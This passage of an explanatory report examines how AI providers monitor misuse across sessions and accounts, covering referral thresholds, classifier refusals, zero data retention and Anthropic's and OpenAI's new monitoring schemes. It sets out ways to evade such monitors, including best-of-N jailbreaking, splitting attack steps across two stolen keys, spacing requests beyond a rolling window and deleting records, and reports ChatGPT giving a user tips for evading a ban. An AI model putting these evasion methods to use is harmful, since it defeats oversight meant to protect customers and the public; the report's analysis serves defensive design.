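The failure to alert the police and the failure to link the accounts need different remedies. A lower threshold for referral could have led OpenAI to alert the police in June 2025, even if it had never linked the accounts. Better linking could have stopped the user from continuing on the second account, or prompted another review with more evidence. Nobody can know whether either would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI found the second account once it had a name, which suggests that identity information can help link accounts when other signals don't.

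The company's internal decision is in dispute. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation by people who were at the school that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and the department in charge of public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that department was involved or that public relations played any part.

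More evidence may come out soon. On December 3, a US judge ordered OpenAI to release the shooter's chat logs on December 8, except for some passages about weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Mother Jones had already investigated and reported that ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

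OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for referral. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. This change should catch more dangerous people who don't give specifics. It will probably also send police to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting anger, since very few violent conversations are followed by an attack.

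*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the company gave no baseline for that figure, which works out to just over two referrals a day. Even if ChatGPT still had only the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025, that would be about one referral for every 2.5 million users. Whether that is too many or too few depends on how many referrals identified a real danger and how many dangerous users OpenAI did not refer.

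Reports of child sexual exploitation are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 made to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in itself, whereas referring somebody for a violent conversation requires predicting what that person will do.

Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic had reported a Claude conversation to the police, and criticised the company for having no published threshold for doing so. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from these safety systems examine them. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. Such a law would make decisions easier to check, but companies afraid of a penalty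 might report anything that sounded violent.

### How one person's misuse affects everyone else's service

Providers often change an assistant for other users because of what they learn from banned accounts. Anthropic used its analysis of the 832 accounts to update the classifiers built into Claude. In response to distillation, it also made Claude give a summary of its internal reasoning instead of the full text. From Fable 5.1 onwards, new API accounts can't alter the earlier parts of a conversation that the model has already reasoned about. This restriction also applies to honest developers who want to correct an old message.

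Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported in October that OpenAI was tightening ChatGPT's limits on information about weapons and past mass attacks. ChatGPT will give users of all ages less detail about past attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking, even to details available elsewhere online. A historian or school safety planner will therefore get a less useful answer because other people might misuse a full one.

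OpenAI also plans to make ChatGPT more cautious with a user whose own recent chats contain warning signs. Such a limit affects far fewer innocent people than one applied to everyone. But a user can avoid it by opening a new account, unless the provider can link that account to the old one.

The provider can tighten a safeguard by lowering the score at which the classifier refuses a request, or by retraining the classifier on new examples. Lowering the score takes effect at once, but the classifier then refuses more suspicious-looking requests from defenders as well as intruders. Retraining takes longer, but it can teach the classifier to tell the two groups apart if their requests differ.

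An average refusal rate can obscure large increases for some users. Suppose 1% of all harmless requests resemble steps in an attack, and a lower threshold raises the refusal rate for these from 1% to 10%, while the rate for other harmless requests stays at 0.1%. The overall rate rises only from 0.11% to 0.20%, which the provider might well consider acceptable. But if half of the security team's requests resemble attack steps, the team's rate rises from 0.55% to 5.05%, or from about one request in 180 to one in 20.

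*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* separately measured refusals of unrelated traffic and of 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of help that an attacker would need. A defence could refuse at most 0.5% of the unrelated requests and 1% of the lookalikes. None of the ten defences tested could stop the attacks within those limits. This suggests that a provider facing careful attackers can't solve the problem just by adjusting its threshold. The results don't show that monitors fail against careless attackers, because the test deliberately used attackers whom the provider could not link.

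Retraining quickly is also risky. Suppose the ten accounts sent 400 requests, of which only 12 helped with the intrusion. If the provider labels all 400 as harmful, the classifier gets 388 misleading examples and may start refusing ordinary programming questions. Even the 12 need careful handling, because the software firm could have sent most of them. They are useful for training a cross-session monitor that evaluates them together, but a single-session monitor trained on them one at a time would learn to refuse innocent people.

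Before deploying a retrained classifier, the provider can run it on live traffic without letting it refuse anything, then have people check what it would have blocked. The provider should separately test harmless requests that resemble misuse. If the classifier refuses none of 3,000 such requests from security teams, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate for requests of that kind is below 0.1%. With only 100 requests, the same result would support only an upper limit of about 3%.

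Stricter safeguards can also push attackers to other models. Anthropic found that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. If a provider tightens safeguards only on its newest model, the change burdens honest users of that model while the attacker moves to an older one.

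To retrain a classifier without refusing more innocent people, the provider needs harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. The software firm's security team produces such harmless examples every day, but the provider can use them only if it has kept them and the firm's contract allows their use.

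## Monitoring when customers want no records kept

Many business customers use the assistant under zero data retention (ZDR), so the provider keeps none of their prompts or replies after processing a request. A safety classifier can still check each request as it comes in, but the provider can't compare the request with earlier sessions.

### What a comparison has to remember

*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Under zero data retention (ZDR), no record of the first conversation remains when the second begins, so even a perfect monitor could not connect the two.

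The provider therefore has to keep something from the first conversation. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that providers disagree only about how much of the original text they need besides their warning signals.

A monitoring system can store much less than the whole conversation. Even under its older zero-data-retention (ZDR) arrangement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. Three moderately high scores from one customer in a week suggest that something may be wrong, but they don't show whether the three requests are related. Storing embeddings would help with that, but they would also record roughly what each request was about. A reviewer usually needs the text itself to decide whether a programmer had permission to scan a network, but the text is also what the customer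 would least want stolen.

### Not storing, not training, not reading

Providers make similar-sounding promises that protect customers against different things. If a provider promises not to train on a hospital's prompts, no patient's details will enter the next model's weights, but a copy may still stay on the provider's servers for a month. If it promises that its staff won't read the prompts, its software may still analyse them, and a thief can still steal the copy or a court can order the provider to hand it over. If it promises not to store the prompts, there will be no copy to steal or hand over.

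Even then, the provider's computers handle the text. A model can't summarise a patient's notes without having them in memory, so ZDR can only limit how long the text stays there. If the hospital's two thousand staff each have ten sessions a day, a 30-day store holds 600,000 sessions. Someone who broke into that store for an hour could copy all of them. Under ZDR, the same intruder would get only the text processed during that hour.

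Customers have different reasons for wanting no records kept. A US hospital needs a business associate agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf, so each new holder of the data requires another agreement. Banks have to satisfy their examiners. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk includes security chiefs from the largest US banks. Its members worked with Anthropic on who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see and when a human may look, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Law firms hold privileged papers that outsiders may not read.

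Some organizations outside regulated industries also object to having records kept. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions. This example comes from *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The law often doesn't require zero data retention (ZDR) for hospitals. Anthropic offers customers covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a separate arrangement under which it can keep data with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and it tells them they don't need ZDR as well. A hospital that still insists on ZDR has the sensible aim of reducing the damage from a future breach, but it has some room to negotiate over retention.

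### The 30-day rule of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform that offered them. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule changed practice only for organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), since the company already stored consumer conversations for safety purposes.

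One of its reasons was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance, 300 of them have a combined chance of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The attacker has only about a 10% chance of having succeeded after ten attempts, so a monitor that detects the repetition by then can usually stop the attack in time. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier attempts treats each one as the first. Anthropic's other examples were state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which may involve many requests that look nothing like one another.

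Under the June terms, Anthropic employees could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers had this access. Their software prevented them from copying or downloading anything, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Eligible customers could also encrypt the data with their own keys.

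By October, the wording of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* was somewhat looser. Its example of when staff may look had changed from a flag for "potential serious harm" to one for "potential harm", and it no longer included the bar on copying and downloading. The practice may not have changed, but a bank's lawyers would still want to know about the new wording, because the wording is what they can hold the provider to.

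In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. Anthropic still considered the rule essential.

Some of the angriest complaints came from customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several companies. With earlier Claude models, their prompts had stayed inside Amazon's systems, and Anthropic never saw them. Security teams had approved Bedrock on that basis. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted Fable 5 had to choose a setting that sent prompts and replies to Anthropic. Amazon warned them that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

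According to Anthropic's own page, published at the same time, the retained data stayed in the customer's AWS environment. The two accounts contradicted each other, so a hospital trying to work out whether it needed a new agreement with Anthropic would have got a different answer from each. Amazon's later documentation matches Anthropic's version. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores and processes the retained text and does not share it with the companies that make the models.

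European customers also worried about American legal demands for their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, pointed out that an American company holding their prompts could receive such a demand under a US law, the CLOUD Act. A German commenter quoted by InfoQ expected the rule to be a deal-breaker for his own company and many like it.

Farris also criticised how Amazon introduced the change. The command that switches retention on went live in the same minute as the models, with no warning to security teams. Amazon had provided a way to block it across a whole organisation, but described it only in a subsection of the documentation. Changes to the new setting also went to a different log from the rest of Bedrock. A bank that monitored only the usual log would not have noticed an engineer switching retention on to try the new model.

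### Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

OpenAI responded on August 19 by previewing Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) presented it as a way to look for patterns across related interactions while still offering zero data retention. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider release in September.

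The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was about to soften its rule, and Anthropic confirmed it. On September 1, the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than a hundred customers. Eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. A public beta followed in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

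The two systems work in much the same way. In OpenAI's, the usual classifiers check the customer's request, and the prompt and reply then go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that uses its own storage, where the content is encrypted with customer keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated systems search the stored material for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity.

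OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to take action against the customer, but its staff still don't get the conversation. If the software firm thinks the alert is a mistake, it can check its own records and choose which to share with OpenAI in an appeal.

With EFS, prompts and replies are stored in the customer's own cloud account, which can be on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic says the systems check for problems including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

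Each finding produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it from the customer's storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that gathers the company's other security alerts. To see what happened, the team opens the conversation in the customer's own store. Once the data reaches that store, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.

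Customers can turn on three parts of EFS separately: storage in their own account, encryption with their own keys, and review without any Anthropic staff. A law firm may care most about keeping people from reading its data, while a bank may want to control the encryption keys.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing encrypted storage of its own | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer turns this on |
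| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it turns this on |
| What software reads it | OpenAI's automated safety systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on the platforms they manage |
| Who gets the alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |
| Who can act | The customer can investigate; OpenAI can enforce its rules | The customer investigates; the announcement gives no procedure for action by Anthropic |
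| What the provider learns | The type of activity and how serious it is | The announcement does not specify |

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December, so many details of OpenAI's design remain unknown. Anthropic published a white paper on its June retention rule, but its September announcement of EFS contained few technical details.

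Anthropic charges nothing extra for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storing and reading the data. EFS does not change the model's behaviour or rate limits, but it disables some features. Anthropic's API rejects new batch jobs, which the hospital might use to summarise a thousand letters overnight, and its service for hosting agents does not run sessions. On the strongest models, a customer that uses its own encryption key also loses structured outputs, which force a reply into fixed fields.

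### The rules in December 2026

Anthropic now uses the term "covered models" for those that require 30-day data retention. The six covered models are versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's original zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, now called "Legacy ZDR", excludes them unless Anthropic makes an exception.

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
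| Anthropic's API, covered models, standard terms | All prompts and replies for 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's API, Legacy ZDR | Nothing once it has replied, apart from exceptions for flagged content and the law | Nobody, outside those exceptions |
| Anthropic's API, EFS with customer storage and automated review | Nothing once the data is in the customer's storage | The customer's staff and automated systems |
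| Amazon Bedrock, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Amazon keeps all traffic for up to 30 days; customers eligible for EFS have ZDR until December 31 | Amazon's reviewers, if a classifier has flagged it |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Amazon keeps only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days; eligible customers can request full ZDR | Automated systems |
| OpenAI's API, ZDR | Nothing, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse | OpenAI's reviewers, for those images |

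One exception is that Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, even if the customer has ZDR. If a nurse asks about a lethal dose and a classifier mistakes the question for a threat, her session could be kept for that long instead of the ordinary 30 days. The clause refers to ZDR in general and doesn't explain how it applies under EFS, where Anthropic is not supposed to keep a copy at all. A customer would benefit from clarifying this in its contract.

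A customer's data can also fall outside ZDR if they use a feature that needs storage. When somebody runs code in Anthropic's containers, for example, the data can remain there for up to 30 days. For most such features, nothing stops the request or warns the user. A hospital administrator may therefore believe that ZDR covers all of the hospital's data when a programmer has switched on a tool that stores some of it.

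Customers with Legacy ZDR who want the strongest models but not EFS can turn on 30-day retention in just one workspace. The hospital could give its research team a workspace with Fable 5.2 for work on invented patients, while the wards keep an older model and ZDR. But the doctors, who might benefit most from the better model, wouldn't get it.

### An intruder with two stolen keys

The published descriptions don't cover whether either system can link one customer's activity to another's. OpenAI gives coordination across accounts as a reason for its design, and Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts". But one organisation can have thousands of accounts, so both phrases could refer to comparisons within a single customer.

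An intruder who had stolen keys from both the hospital and the software firm could exploit the difference. In the earlier example of a cross-session monitor, three requests scored 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, and the monitor reviewed a group of requests once its scores added up to 1.2. If the intruder sends the first two requests through the hospital and the third through the firm, the total is 0.75 in the hospital's store and 0.50 in the firm's. Neither total triggers a review, though the combined total of 1.25 would.

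OpenAI's category-and-severity signals wouldn't help here because neither customer's records produce a signal. To catch the intruder, the system would have to send out data, such as an embedding and a score for every moderately suspicious request, before either case looked serious. OpenAI would then learn a good deal more than it has promised to limit itself to. The customers would have to accept some trace of their prompts outside their own storage, which is roughly what they objected to in June.

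Misuse is also harder to detect when it spans platforms. On Bedrock and on Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its own environment. An attacker who used one stolen key at Amazon and another at Anthropic would therefore leave records in two separately run systems.

The systems can still help against stolen keys. When a thief uses the hospital's key for the whole intrusion, all the evidence is in one store, and the hospital can compare it with months of knowledge about what its staff normally do. The hospital can also cancel the key and issue a new one within minutes, without waiting for the provider to decide who the real customer is.

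### When software does the reading

Both companies emphasise that their staff can't see the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that this doesn't mean their systems can't see it. To look for patterns, the provider's software has to decrypt and read the data, wherever it is stored. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". The provider decides what that software looks for and can change it later. As of August, neither company had disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit of its design.

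Customers already trust the provider's software with every prompt, since the model has to read the prompt to answer it. This is the usual reply to objections to monitoring, but monitoring adds a second reading days or weeks later, for a purpose the customer didn't choose. A bug in the monitor could also expose a month of records at once.

Confidential computing could make the promise easier to check. It runs a program in a part of the chip's memory that even the machine's owner can't inspect. In a step called remote attestation, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program. The hospital's key system could compare this fingerprint with that of a version it had approved, and release the decryption key only if they matched. If the provider added a line of code that copied prompts to its staff, the fingerprint would change and the system would withhold the key. Google's system for training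 keyboard models, described earlier, relies on the same idea.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, discusses these methods for safety checks on cloud AI. It also lists problems: where to draw the boundary of trust, how to handle appeals and incidents, and what to do about software updates. Updates may be the most awkward, because the provider wants to change its monitor within hours when a new jailbreak appears. If every bank must inspect and approve the new version first, the monitor will be out of date for days. If they approve every version automatically, the fingerprint proves only that they are running whatever the provider sent.

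OpenAI's preview doesn't specify whether Private Safety Processing uses attestation. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible, because security products have worked from derived signals for a generation, but hard to verify. With the provider's permission, the software firm's security team could check part of it itself by splitting a harmless imitation of an attack over several sessions and seeing whether an alert arrives. That would test whether the monitor detects the attack, but it wouldn't show who else can read the records.

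### Who answers the alerts

Under EFS, alerts go to the customer, who has to find people to handle them, as Help Net Security pointed out when Anthropic announced the system. The workload depends on the false-positive rate, which neither company included in its announcement.

The strict setting in the cross-session test by Brown and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. At the hospital, which has 20,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce 294 false alarms daily. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 24 hours, or the work of three full-time reviewers. TwinGate stayed below 0.2% in its own test, and a rate of 0.2% would produce 40 false alarms a day, which would take a little over three hours to review. The actual number may be much lower still, since discharge letters rarely resemble hacking attempts.

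There are good reasons to let the hospital do this work. A reviewer there can check whether the account belongs to the pharmacy, then call the pharmacist. A reviewer at Anthropic would have only the text, and would be reading about patients. Many customers in regulated industries already have staff cleared to see such material, and these customers told Anthropic they wanted those staff to do the reviewing. Gogia's comment on OpenAI's system, that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it, also applies here.

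This design suits a large bank better than a small clinic. The customers who helped Anthropic with it included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and a quarter of the hundred largest US companies. Help Net Security notes that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. A clinic with twenty staff may have nobody who knows how to respond to a warning about lateral movement (an intruder moving from one computer to the next). If the clinic ignores its alerts, nobody will stop the attack, even though the evidence is in the clinic's own storage.

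### When the customer is the attacker

More seriously, the person who opens the alerts may be the one who caused them. If the intruder sets up a company that qualifies for EFS, the warnings about its misuse go to the intruder. These warnings may even help the intruder, because each one shows which combination of requests the monitor noticed.

How bad this is depends on what else the provider receives. OpenAI gets the category and severity of each alert and can act on them, so a dishonest customer can't hide an alert by deleting it. The customer can refuse to share its records, but then it has a poor case for an appeal. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there", but doesn't cover what happens if they do nothing. Anthropic probably has a procedure for this that it hasn't described.

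Classifiers still check every request as it arrives and can block it, whoever the customer is. Customers need approval for these arrangements, so a new shell company would have trouble getting them. Most misuse at a legitimate business comes from people the business wants to catch. If one of the software firm's programmers uses her work account to attack a former employer, the alert goes to the firm's security team, not to her.

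Tampering is harder to rule out, because a customer that controls the storage and the keys might delete incriminating records before the monitor reads them, or withdraw the key. The provider could store a hash of each record, which would let the monitor check that every record was present and unchanged without the provider keeping any text. If some were missing, the provider could suspend service. Neither company has described such a check in its announcement, though requests to Fable 5 already fail if the organisation has not arranged the required retention.

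For serious threats, OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger in theory, since two parties learn that something has happened. It also gives the provider power that some customers won't like. OpenAI could cut off a bank because of a category and a severity score, without being able to read the underlying evidence. To get its service back, the bank would have to show OpenAI confidential material or rely on OpenAI accepting an explanation without it.

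### Waiting for the window to pass

Old sessions drop out of a rolling window, so an attacker can try to wait until earlier activity is no longer analysed. Anthropic didn't give the length of its monitor's window in its announcement. The June rule required 30 days' storage, but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never argued for that number. DeepLearning.AI expected the same 30 days to apply to customers' own storage, while The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies.

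If a monitor reviews activity only after three suspicious requests within 30 days, an intruder can avoid review by sending one every 16 days. The first and third are then 32 days apart, so no 30-day window contains all three. At that pace, a ten-step attack takes 144 days, during which the company may repair the flaw or change the stolen password. With a 90-day window, the intruder would have to wait 46 days between steps, and the same attack would take more than a year.

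Tripling the retention window triples the number of conversations that a breach could expose, and the customer pays to store them. The monitor also has to sort through more innocent coincidences. Three suspicious-looking questions from a programmer in one month may indicate misuse, but almost any programmer will ask that many in a year.

The provider could keep full records for a month and a short summary for longer, such as the subject and score of each suspicious session. An attacker who worked slowly over several months would then leave a trace, while most patients' notes would still be deleted on schedule. But the customer would have to agree, and a bank that has just negotiated zero retention may object to summaries being kept for a year.

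Even a short monitoring window would catch a lot of misuse. Best-of-N jailbreaking is only useful if the attacker can try many variations quickly, and a thief with a stolen key has to use it before somebody cancels it. Well-funded spies who already have a foothold and don't need quick results have the most to gain from waiting, and they are among the attackers Anthropic cited when it introduced the rule.

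### Personal accounts and the 2025 court order

People with personal accounts can't get any of these arrangements. OpenAI's ZDR does not cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic's does not cover its consumer plans, even when people use them in Claude Code. Providers keep these users' conversations for the periods described earlier, which run up to five years at Anthropic.

A provider can more easily study an intruder who uses ten accounts if they are personal accounts, because it has records of all of them in one place. It can also more easily study everyone else on personal plans. If a doctor pastes a referral letter into her personal account because the hospital's assistant is slow, she gives up the protections the hospital negotiated without the patient knowing.

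Court orders can also delay deletion. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased themselves. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that OpenAI said customers with ZDR were unaffected because it had never had their data.

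That episode is the best practical argument for ZDR. Users who pressed delete had done everything the product allowed, but a court order in a dispute between two companies overrode their choice, without OpenAI having to break a promise. A policy of deleting everything after 30 days would be open to the same kind of order, because the last 30 days of records would still exist when the judge signed it.

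Moving the records to the customer changes who might be ordered to produce them. DeepLearning.AI notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against the AI provider could reach logs on a customer's servers. The hospital also has to consider lawsuits against itself. If a doctor asks the assistant about a patient who later dies, the provider has no transcript under Legacy ZDR, but under EFS the hospital may have one in its own storage, encrypted with its own keys, and the family's lawyers can ask for it. Their request may well be justified if the assistant got the dose wrong.
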